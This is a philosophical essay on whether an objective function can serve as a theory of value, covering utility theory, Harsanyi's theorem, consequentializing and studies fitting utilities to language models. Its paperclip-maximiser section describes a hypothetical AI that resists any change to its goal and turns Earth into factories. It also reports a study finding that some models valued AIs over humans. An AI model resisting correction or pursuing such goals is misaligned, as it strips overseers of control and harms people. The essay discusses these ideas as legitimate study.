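# Whether an objective function can serve as a theory of value

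## What an objective function is, and what a theory of value claims

An objective function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. An optimiser, which may be a computer program, a firm or a person, tries to make that number as high as possible. A phone's route planner, for example, scores each route by its expected driving time, with shorter times scoring higher, and displays the route with the highest score. People can write or use such a program without believing that driving time is what matters in life.

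A theory of value is an account of what is good, better or worse, and of what makes it so. Like an objective function, it can rank outcomes. Economists describe people as maximising a function, engineers train machines to maximise one, and according to many moral theories, people should bring about the best outcome they can. Whether an objective function could serve as a theory of value depends on the meaning of several terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

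### Utility and reward

A utility function is an objective function that represents an agent's preferences by giving a higher number to whichever of any two options the agent prefers. Suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus and the bus to driving. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order, and so do 50, 7 and 0. Neither set records the reasons for her preferences, which might be that she likes reading on trains or hates parking.

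Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) traces part of the history that explains why the word "utility" can be confusing. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. They wanted something measurable, so they used people's desires, and the money people would pay, as an indirect measure of welfare. Later economists dropped the view about consciousness and took the satisfaction of preferences, which had been a way of measuring welfare, to be what welfare is.

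A reward function is a rule that scores each action a learning system takes, and the system is trained to maximise its total score. A robot vacuum cleaner might gain a point for each patch of dirt it picks up and lose five for each collision, and training would then shift its behaviour towards higher totals. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works this way, also uses "value" as a technical term. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) quotes the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, where rewards come first and values are predictions of rewards. A "value function" in this sense estimates how many more points the system can expect from its current state, without implying that points are good.

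### Theories of value and moral theories

"Good" has several meanings in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008, revised 2025) distinguishes them with four sentences. "Pleasure is good" identifies pleasure as a kind of thing worth having. "It is good that you came" describes a state of affairs as good without qualification, which philosophers call good *simpliciter*. "It is good for him to talk to her" concerns wellbeing, or how well a life goes for the one living it. "That is a good knife" rates a thing as a member of its kind, and in the same sense someone can be a good thief.

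Someone might think that only pleasure is good in itself, and that a dinner party is therefore good to the extent that the guests enjoy it. This is a small theory of value that ranks dinner parties and gives the reason for the ranking.

A moral theory is an account of which acts are right, wrong or permitted, and why. For example, it would cover whether you may break a promise to help a friend move house because you got a better invitation. A theory of value may form one part of a moral theory, but judgements of value and judgements of right and wrong can differ. Thomas Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) describes duties that can make it wrong to kill one innocent person intentionally even if the killing would save five. On such a view, the act with the best overall outcome can be wrong. Hurka also points out that many things happen without anyone choosing them or being able to prevent them. Such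 events, including earthquakes, can be bad without being wrong.

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. In the Stanford entry's version, you ought to do whatever it would be best for you to do. Suppose a consequentialist has promised to help a friend carry boxes but could go to a party instead. She would weigh the friend's inconvenience and the loss of trust against the pleasures of the party, and would keep the promise only if doing so had the better outcome. She needs a theory of value to make that comparison. Preference utilitarianism supplies one, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total fulfilment of preferences.

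### The paperclip maximiser

Route planners and vacuum cleaners make poor test cases, because people build them for human purposes and turn them off afterwards. Researchers prefer an imaginary agent whose objective has no human purpose behind it.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A single-minded maximiser is an agent that has only one final goal and never reaches a point where it has enough. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, whose only final goal is more paperclips.

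The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, with a single goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as it can. In his story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom argued that it would resist any attempt to change its goal, because an agent judges its options by the goal it holds when it chooses. An agent that wants paperclips would reject becoming one that wants something else, because the change would yield fewer paperclips. He confined this argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, and he allowed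 that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, might not have one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the writer Sam Harris that the example was his as far as he knew, but that "it could still be Bostrom" (MIRI, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”*, 2018). In March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians mailing list about a machine devoted to making paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper that summer but must have written it some time earlier, so the dates do not settle who thought of the example first.

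The two versions differ in how the machine gets its goal. Yudkowsky worried that developers would aim at one goal and end up with a machine that has another, not that someone would tell an AI to run a paperclip factory. The machine's utility function would be as if chosen at random, and its maximum would happen to be a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong has therefore renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. How the machine gets its goal hardly matters for the philosophical questions, because both versions end with a highly capable agent pursuing something that humans find nearly worthless.

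Yudkowsky distinguishes this agent from one that merely makes a lot of paperclips. Suppose a visitor from another dimension offered our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for each paperclip. People would get very good at making paperclips, and they would keep up farming and scientific research so that production could continue, but they would value the paperclips only as a means of getting the resources. Yudkowsky argues that the maximiser could be just as effective while wanting paperclips for their own sake. This applies the orthogonality thesis, which *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) formulates as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

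The example specifies what the machine pursues and how capable it is, but not whether it has experiences. Bostrom wrote of its inner conscious life "if it has one". The example also does not require the machine to believe that paperclips are good.

### Where an objective and a theory of value seem to differ

An objective belongs to one agent, whereas a theory of value applies to everyone. If one driver's route planner minimises minutes and another's avoids motorways, that difference is not a disagreement. But if pleasure alone is good, then a person who thinks knowledge is also good in itself is mistaken, whatever she pursues. Some philosophers reject this picture of value. Heathwood quotes Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people use "good" only in relation to the speaker, "there being nothing simply or absolutely so". The Stanford entry describes a more recent view, held by Paul Ziff and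 Stephen Finlay, that every statement about goodness is relative to some end or purpose. If they are right, having an objective is much closer to having a view about the good than it seems.

An agent's objective is roughly like a thermostat's setting. A setting of 19 degrees cannot be false, though the owner can be wrong about what the setting is or whether it will keep the house comfortable. A theory of value, by contrast, is usually understood to be true or false. Noncognitivists in ethics disagree, because they think that calling something good expresses an attitude, and that attitudes are not true or false in the way beliefs are.

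An objective ranks outcomes, but a theory of value is also supposed to explain why one outcome is better than another. People can agree on the whole ranking and still disagree about the reason for it. For example, they may disagree about whether we want things because they are good for us, or whether things are good for us because we want them. Heathwood mentions this old puzzle, which is known as the Euthyphro objection.

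According to the Stanford entry, many moral philosophers have held that a complete ranking of things from better to worse would still leave out which of them are *good*. For example, the least bad of five disasters ranks first but is still a disaster. The entry also gives a reply, by analogy with height. To know whether someone is tall, you need to know who is taller than whom, plus a standard that the context supplies, and "good" may work in the same way.

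The remaining difference is scale. One agent's score is in minutes and another's in paperclips, and neither objective determines how many paperclips equal a minute. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives more refined numbers from one agent's choices among gambles, but these don't share a scale across agents either. A theory of value that adds up gains across individuals therefore needs interpersonal comparisons, judgements that one individual gains more or less than another. These have to come from a source other than the separate objectives.

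### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Roff defends a view close to the claim that having an objective amounts to holding a theory of value. She compares a reinforcement learner with a hedonistic act utilitarian. The learner uses its reward signal to find the act with the highest expected return, and the utilitarian uses the pleasure and pain each act will bring about for the same purpose. Roff takes the learner's mathematics to represent the utilitarian's logic. The dispute is over whether this similarity in how they select acts also shows that the learner takes something to be good.

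Yudkowsky's description of the paperclip maximiser suggests the opposite. The machine only has to work out, repeatedly, which policy leads to the most paperclips and carry it out. Which policy does so is a question of fact, and on his account the process need not involve any "ought". Harris replied that the same description fits human beings, whose talk of "ought" he regards as a way of talking about certain facts.

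Could the correct theory of value be written as an objective function? This question is about the theory's form, and it would make sense even if no agent ever pursued the objective. If total pleasure were the only good, a rule scoring each outcome by its total pleasure would seem to be enough. The rule is less obvious if there are several goods with no common measure. A moral theory that forbids killing one person to save five raises a further difficulty, because it appears to rule out the highest-scoring act. For such cases, philosophers have a technique called consequentializing, which restates a moral theory as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome without changing its verdicts on acts.

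A machine that succeeds at its objective by making a billion paperclips is good at making paperclips, in the sense in which someone can be a good thief. It is much less clear whether the paperclips are good *for* the machine, or good simpliciter, and philosophers disagree about how those two are related. The Stanford entry describes an "agglomerative" theory, which John Rawls attributed to utilitarians, on which good simpliciter is the sum of what is good for each individual. On that theory, any benefit to the machine would be included if the machine is among the individuals whose good counts. Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard each hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. G. E. Moore, by contrast, had trouble making sense of "good for" at all.

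An answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. A utilitarian who thinks pleasure is the only good can hold that the correct theory of value has the form of an objective function, that the paperclip maximiser holds no theory of value, and that its success benefits nobody. A preference utilitarian could agree with the first two claims but still count the machine's success as good if the machine has preferences of the kind that matter.

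### Fulfilment, felt satisfaction and wellbeing

Whether success is good for an agent depends on what wellbeing consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes wellbeing as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". This excludes things like money, which are good only for what they lead to.

"Getting satisfaction" can mean having a desire fulfilled or feeling content. A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not anyone knows or feels it. Heathwood discusses an example from Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. His desire is fulfilled, but he feels no contentment. If the stranger had stayed ill and someone had told Parfit otherwise, he would have felt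 content even though his desire was unfulfilled. Economists generally use "preference satisfaction" to mean fulfilment. If the paperclip maximiser has desires, a new paperclip in a distant galaxy fulfils one of them even if the machine never detects it and has no feelings.

Parfit also divided theories of wellbeing into three types, a division that is now standard. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions before arguing for a more expansive classification. The three types differ on Rawls's example of a talented person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns.

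On hedonist accounts, whatever would make someone's life happiest is best for him. The grass-counter does well if he enjoys the counting. A paperclip maximiser could do well or badly only if it had pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

On desire-based accounts, what is best for someone is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. The grass-counter does well if he gets the counts he wants, even if, in the standard form of the theory, they bring him no contentment. Versions differ over which desires matter. One common version includes only desires for things wanted for their own sake, and another replaces a person's actual desires with those he would have if he knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts.

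On objective-list accounts, at least some things are good or bad for us independently of our attitudes towards them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual candidates. A grass-counter who has neither is missing something, even if he is cheerful and wants nothing else. The implications for a paperclip maximiser depend on which goods are on the list and whether a machine can have them.

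## What a utility function measures

The commuter's numbers for train, bus and car show only the order of preference, not how strongly the commuter prefers the train to the bus. A theory of value that weighs one person's gain against another's loss requires the sizes of such differences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive sizes from an agent's choices among gambles.

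### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A gamble, for this purpose, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one entry. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four axioms, which come to this when applied to an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
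- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A after someone mixes the same chance of a third gamble, C, into both.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B in her eyes, and some other gamble between A and C is worse.

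She must also treat a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, its utility, and she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

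Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use fruit to show how utilities are assigned. Suppose you like bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. Bananas get a utility of 1 and coconuts 0. To find the utility of a strawberry, you compare getting one for certain with a gamble that gives you a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. You will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and keep the strawberry if p is close to 0. You will be indifferent at some value of p in between, and if that value is 0.7, the utility of a strawberry is 0.7.

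The averaging rule follows from substitution. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.3 by the same test, and you are offered an even chance of a strawberry or an apple. You are indifferent between each fruit and its matching gamble on bananas and coconuts, so you can replace each fruit with its gamble. Your overall chance of a banana is then half of 0.7 plus half of 0.3, or 0.5. This is the utility of the mixed gamble, and also the average of the two fruits' utilities.

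The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. Any function u' = au + b, with a > 0, represents the same preferences. With a = 10 and b = 5, coconuts get 5, strawberries 12 and bananas 15. The ratio of the coconut-strawberry gap to the strawberry-banana gap is still 7 to 3. Because the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, it is meaningless to say that one option has "twice as much utility" as another, or to compare your number for bananas directly with mine.

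Other transformations fail. If we squared the original numbers, strawberries would have 0.49, while the gamble with a 70 per cent chance of a banana would still average 0.7. We would then wrongly predict that you prefer the gamble.

The theorem derives an agent's utilities from its preferences, though it is easy to misread it as a description of how the agent chooses. If strawberries have a utility of 0.7 for you, that number reflects your preferences and isn't the reason you prefer strawberries to apples.

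### Two paperclip maximisers

Two hypothetical paperclip maximisers always prefer more paperclips to fewer. One is neutral about risk, and its utility function for n paperclips is u(n) = n. The other is cautious, with u(n) = √n. Each can choose between 100 paperclips for certain and a coin toss that yields 200 or nothing.

The neutral machine gives the certain option a utility of 100. The coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 200, also 100, so the machine is indifferent. For the cautious machine, the certain option has a utility of 10 and the coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × √200, or about 7.07, so it takes the 100 paperclips. It would prefer any certain number of paperclips over 50 to the toss, since √50 is also about 7.07.

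Yet the two machines always agree about which of two definite outcomes is better. Both functions, n and √n, rise with every added paperclip, so both machines prefer a universe with 201 paperclips to one with 200. If a theory of value were only a ranking of outcomes, and each machine's preferences were its theory, they would hold the same theory. The functions still differ, because no choice of a and b makes a·n + b equal to √n, but this difference affects the machines' preferences only when outcomes are uncertain.

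Two explanations fit all the cautious machine's choices. Each additional paperclip might matter less to it than the one before, or every paperclip might matter equally and the machine might dislike risk.

### Arrow's objection and Bernoulli's Hypothesis

The economist Kenneth Arrow saw in 1951 that the theorem leaves this open. Broome quotes his argument at length in *Lessons from economics*. If you square every number on the utility scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method produces, you can describe the same agent as maximising the expected value of the square root of the new numbers, and you will predict the same choices. For the cautious machine, the squared scale is the number of paperclips, so on that scale the hundredth paperclip adds as much as the first.

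Arrow granted that the original scale is more convenient, because it lets us take a plain average. But he thought the theorem "has nothing to do with welfare considerations", especially when a society is choosing between policies whose outcomes are certain. If we used the scale to measure welfare, he argued, people's tastes for gambling would govern how a society distributes its income. A person who turns down favourable bets would count as someone who gets little from extra money, even though she may only be nervous about risk.

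The philosopher John Broome attributes much of the trouble to economists' use of "utility" in two senses. When they judge policies, a person's utility is her good, which policy is supposed to promote. When they explain behaviour, her utility is the value of a function that represents her preferences, so she maximises it by definition. The two kinds of utility would rank her options in the same order if she always preferred what was better for her, but a smoker may prefer another cigarette even though it is worse for her.

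Even if a person prefers options in the order of how good they are for her, her utility function measures how much better one is than another only under a further assumption, which Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis. If w is her wellbeing and u is her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the hypothesis is that u = aw + b, where a > 0. It implies that one unit of benefit for certain is as good for her as an even chance of two units or none. Broome imagines that how good a day is for you depends on how many hours you spend thinking about philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is no better for you than a coin toss between two hours and none. He finds this implausible, since the risk itself may be bad for you.

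The name comes from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 showed that a sensible theory of risk need not treat money neutrally. Having $100 can be better than an even chance of $0 or $200. Bernoulli did not extend this point to wellbeing. Broome thinks that twentieth-century economists kept assuming neutrality about risk to wellbeing partly because they confused two meanings of "utility". The theory defines utility so that people are neutral about risk to it. If "utility" also means a person's good, it sounds as though people must be neutral about risk to their good.

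The first paperclip adds 1 to the cautious paperclip maximiser's utility, and the two-hundredth adds about 0.035. If paperclips are good for the machine, Bernoulli's Hypothesis implies that the first is roughly 28 times as good for it as the two-hundredth. Without the hypothesis, the two could be equally good for it, even though its preferences over gambles are the same either way.

### Harsanyi's theorem

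These details of measurement bear on one of the main arguments for utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians wanted to add up everyone's wellbeing, but, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out, they offered almost no reason for adding as opposed to combining people's wellbeing in some other way. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived the addition from premises that look harmless. Harsanyi wrote in terms of preferences. Broome restates his aggregation theorem in terms of what is better, and the premises become these:

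- What is better for each individual, among gambles, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- What is better overall, among gambles, satisfies them too.
- If two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this a Pareto principle.)

Harsanyi proved that the overall goodness of an outcome is the sum of individual utilities, once each person's scale has a suitable unit, if three conditions hold. Each person's preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so must the ranking by overall goodness. The third condition is that options equally good for everyone are equally good overall, and an option that is better for someone and worse for no one is better overall.

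Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove a two-person case with very little mathematics. Ann and Bob each do best with a banana and worst with a coconut, so each has a utility scale that runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob. The overall scale runs from 0 for giving them both coconuts to 1 for giving them both bananas. Suppose also that giving one of them a banana and the other a coconut has an overall value of 0.5, whichever of them gets the banana. How good is it, overall, to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

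Suppose a coin toss can allocate fruit to Ann and Bob in two ways. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In the split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, so they are equally good for her. They are also equally good for Bob, who has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. By the Pareto principle, the two tosses are equally good overall.

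If x is the overall value we are looking for, the joint toss is worth half of x, because the outcome with two coconuts has a value of 0. In the split toss, when Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, only Ann's fruit differs from the worst outcome. For her the apple is as good as a 0.6 chance of a banana, and a banana for her alone is worth 0.5 overall, so this outcome is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The split toss is therefore worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.35. The two tosses have equal value, so half of x is 0.35 and x is 0.7, the sum of Ann's part and Bob's.

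The halfway value of 0.5 came from a judgement about overall goodness, not from Ann's or Bob's preferences, and how to put very different agents on one scale is a separate problem. The derivation also depends heavily on the claim that the two tosses are equally good. Someone who cares about equality could object that the split toss always gives one person a coconut and the other something nicer, which the joint toss never does. Greaves accepts that anyone who thinks equality of wellbeing is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject Pareto principles for gambles. The economist Peter Diamond objected instead to making overall goodness obey the expected utility axioms. Broome thinks critics have to choose which premise to reject, because each is plausible and finding the conclusion unattractive isn't enough.

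### The gap between utility and wellbeing

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark granted every premise of Harsanyi's argument but denied that its conclusion is utilitarianism. Harsanyi had shown that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians say that it is a sum of wellbeing.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the moral view Harsanyi's theorem supports can depend on how utility relates to wellbeing. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing, and compare a world where two people each have 5 units of wellbeing with one where one person has 10 and the other has none. Total wellbeing is 10 in both worlds, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Total utility is about 4.47 in the equal world and 3.16 in the unequal one. Harsanyi's theorem would then support prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient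 is. If utility were instead a straight-line function of wellbeing, such as 2w + 3, the theorem would support utilitarianism.

The theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality. With the square-root function, 5 units of wellbeing for certain are better for a person than an even chance of 10 or none. For the same mathematical reason, an equal distribution between two people is better than an unequal one. Broome calls this link remarkable, because dividing things between people raises questions of fairness that one person's gamble does not.

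Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are useful for predicting choices under uncertainty but need not be what people mean by welfare. Weymark added that using them at all is a choice of representation. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) separate the two objections in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. Sen's concern is that an independent measure of welfare might not match the utilities. Weymark's is that the sum of utilities has no special significance, because after a permitted nonlinear rescaling, overall good would no longer be a plain sum of the new numbers.

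Harsanyi never really answered Sen's objection. He replied that Sen would have people choose policies exactly as utilitarians do but refuse to say so, and he called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who defends Harsanyi's conclusion, concedes that Harsanyi failed to understand the objection.

### Replies on Harsanyi's behalf

Broome thinks a better argument was available. It starts from what it means for one amount of wellbeing to be larger than another. Plausibly, the larger amount counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. Suppose that one week's holiday for certain is better for someone than a coin toss between two weeks and none. Compared with the certain week, the toss offers a chance of gaining a second week and an equal chance of losing the first. Since the toss is worse overall, the possible loss counts for more, so we might conclude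 that the first week adds more to her wellbeing than the second would. Her utilities follow the same pattern, since the certain week beats the toss only if going from no weeks to one raises her utility more than going from one to two.

Broome calls this argument weak on its own, since the toss might be worse only because risk is bad for her. Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it, because the same utilities that determine how her gains and losses trade off in a gamble also determine how her gains trade off against other people's. It is more plausible that a quantity is wellbeing if it determines both trade-offs. A prioritarian can still reject this conclusion, but must then supply another measure of wellbeing and explain why it is the right one.

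Weymark did not accept the defences of this kind that he knew of. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he agreed that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he denied that it gives a compelling normative reason to treat differences in utility as meaningful. He argued that another of Broome's proposals relies on facts about the strength of preferences in addition to the axioms.

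Greaves denies that there was a well-defined quantity for Harsanyi to miss. She imagines a team storing cubic packages, who can all see which of two packages is bigger. If someone asks whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide, the question has no answer until he says whether he means twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Greaves suggests that "wellbeing" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People could roughly compare the sizes of benefits, and they agreed, for example, that a hundred dollars does more for someone poor than for someone comfortable. But they had not settled on an exact scale, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method supplies one that fits what they already said.

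On this account, Harsanyi should have said that he was stipulating a definition. Physicists made a similar choice when relativity split the old notion of mass into two quantities and textbook writers had to pick one to call "mass". Greaves accepts that such stipulations have limits. For example, a person can't define "the eradication of poverty" as owning a powerful particle accelerator and then claim that poverty has ended.

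Greaves's argument is weaker if there is a good rival scale, and several people have looked for one. A hedonist could count the smallest noticeable steps in happiness, or use whatever firing rate or hormone level turns out to underlie it. Greaves replies that there is no particular reason why such a physical measure should track how much a change matters. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state of health are as good as a year in a better one, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that this method rules out diminishing returns to a longer life. They also describe a method with fewer built-in assumptions, in which people rank exchanges, judging for example whether swapping a coconut for an apple is a bigger improvement than swapping an apple for a banana. If people can make such judgments without thinking about gambles, Sen has the independent scale he wanted. Sen appealed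 to introspection here, but Greaves doubts that introspection can give a word a precise meaning that usage has not given it. She describes her own conclusion about the word as tentative.

Fleurbaey and Mongin instead grant Sen an independent measure of welfare from the start. They assume that a classical utilitarian, who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, can extend this ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The ranking can then be described both as a sum of welfare and as a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The square-root example shows how this restricts the relation between utility and welfare. A utilitarian is indifferent between two people having 5 units of welfare each and one having 10 while the other has 0, but a sum of square roots favours the equal split, so utility can't be the square root of welfare here. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove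 that, if the possible outcomes are varied enough, each person's utility must be a straight-line function of her welfare.

The argument will not persuade prioritarians, since it starts from a utilitarian ranking. Fleurbaey and Mongin intended it only as an answer to Sen. Greaves has a different objection, that assuming an independent measure begs the question of whether the word "wellbeing" refers to one.

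None of these replies would let us determine what is valuable from an objective function alone. Broome and Greaves both apply Harsanyi's theorem to a ranking of what is better *for* each individual, while the cautious paperclip maximiser's choices give us a ranking of what it prefers. To use that ranking in the theorem, we would first have to accept that getting what it prefers is good for the machine, and we cannot establish that claim about wellbeing from its utility function.

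### Utility functions fitted to language models

We stipulate the paperclip maximiser's preferences, but we have to test whether a real machine has stable preferences at all. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to test this for large language models, the systems trained on text that power chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

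The study tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, an algorithm by default chose roughly 9,000 informative ones for fitting the utilities. The study put each selected pair to a model 20 times, ten in each order because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

The answers varied between repetitions, so the researchers recorded how often each outcome won and fitted a statistical model to the frequencies. Chess ratings work on a similar principle: the more reliably one player beats another, the further apart their ratings. In the fitted model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for noise. The probability that a language model picks x over y is

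P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, for example, x should win about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then checked the fitted utilities against pairs they had held back. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred option in 92.0 per cent of cases, compared with 50.3 per cent when the same procedure was applied to coin-flip answers. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. They could also predict the utilities of outcomes from the internal activity of larger models, but hardly at all from that of the smallest ones. They concluded that language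 models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and reported that some models valued AIs over humans.

The figures are good evidence that the larger models' answers follow an order, but much weaker evidence about the sizes of the gaps. If the two paperclip maximisers took the test, both would pick the larger number of paperclips every time. Their data would be identical, so no fit could distinguish a utility of n from a utility of √n. The gap sizes in a language model's fitted scale come from how inconsistent its answers are and from the bell curve that the researchers assumed.

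Questions about gambles can provide more information, and Mazeika and colleagues asked models about gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The more capable a model was, the closer its utility for a gamble came to the average utility of the possible outcomes. The fitted numbers for the most capable models tested may therefore be close to a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. If so, Arrow's objection would apply to them as it does to anyone's utilities. Like the commuter's numbers, they also leave out the reasons for a preference.

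Other experiments cast doubt on whether answers to such questions reliably show what a model would prefer in another setting. *Utility Engineering* relies on what models say when asked, and wording can change their answers a great deal. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines a different study, in which the reasoning model o1-mini appeared far more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. The original prompt was phrased as a request for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), named the famous dilemmas without describing them and always offered "Yes" before "No". With a prompt that addressed the problems of framing and memorisation, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time, as did the reasoning models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues swap the order of the options, which deals with one of these problems but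 not the others.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as one might expect if those preferences guide action. The experimenters offered models outcomes that choice tests had ranked high or low and had judges compare the quality of the resulting work. None of the models reliably did better work for the outcomes it supposedly preferred, even when the differences in utility were larger. The models had room to improve, since urging them to make an effort produced better results. Giving them time to reason about the offer did not change the finding. A utility function is supposed to represent an agent's preferences, but these rankings predicted the models' answers and not their effort.

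## Whether a moral theory can be written as one function to maximise

Suppose someone's entire moral theory is the rule "never lie". The rule doesn't look like an objective function, because it gives people nothing to maximise and forbids a lie even when the lie would do a lot of good. Several philosophers, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, have argued that we can still consequentialize such a rule by restating it as a ranking of outcomes. If this works for every moral theory, even people who reject consequentialism could write their theories as functions to maximise.

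### The recipe

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant and build them into the act's consequences. For "never lie", it goes like this:

1. Find the features that make acts right or wrong on the theory. Here the only one is whether the act is a lie.
2. Include those features in the outcome. Utilitarians tend to count only what an act causes, such as later pleasure and pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually take an outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. If Ana lies about the rust on a car she is selling, the outcome includes the fact that she lied.
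3. Rank every outcome that contains the lie below every outcome that doesn't.
4. Tell the agent to choose an act whose outcome no available alternative outranks.

Ana then has to tell the buyer about the rust, just as the original rule requires.

Most moral theories have more than one part. Suppose that, under Ana's theory, she must never lie and, within that limit, must make people as happy as she can. An ordinary penalty for lying won't represent this. If a lie subtracts 1,000 points and each unit of happiness adds one, she should lie whenever that would produce more than 1,000 extra units. For absolute rules, Dreier gives the forbidden act a "lexically prior" weight, which works like alphabetical order. Alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only if their first letters match, and Ana's ranking depends on the happiness in two outcomes only if both contain her lie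 or neither does.

An objective function can rank every outcome in which Ana doesn't lie above every outcome in which she does, and otherwise rank outcomes by happiness. It converts each amount of happiness to a number between 0 and 1, with more happiness getting a higher number, and subtracts 1 if Ana lies. Outcomes therefore score below 0 if she lies and above 0 if she doesn't.

A moral theory is harder to write as one function when choices involve risk. Suppose Ana would refuse to accept any chance of lying, however small, in exchange for more happiness. Her preferences violate the continuity axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which a small enough chance of the worst outcome is sometimes worth taking. No function that assigns real numbers to outcomes can therefore represent her preferences by its expected value. Some philosophers have instead used hyperreal numbers, which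 extend the real numbers to include infinitely large ones.

### One lie that would prevent five

Suppose five of Ana's colleagues are each about to tell a lie, and she can stop all of them by telling one herself. A rule against lying still forbids her lie. But if the ranking of outcomes treats lies as equally bad whoever tells them, the outcome with one lie ranks above the outcome with five, and she ought to lie. A heavier penalty for lying would not change this, because it would apply to her colleagues' lies as well.

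Ana's ranking must therefore place the outcome in which she is honest and five others lie above the outcome in which she alone lies. The ranking for Ben, one of the five, must reverse that order, because he lies in the outcome that ranks higher for Ana. Philosophers call such rankings agent-relative. Everyone follows the same rule, but each person has a different function to maximise.

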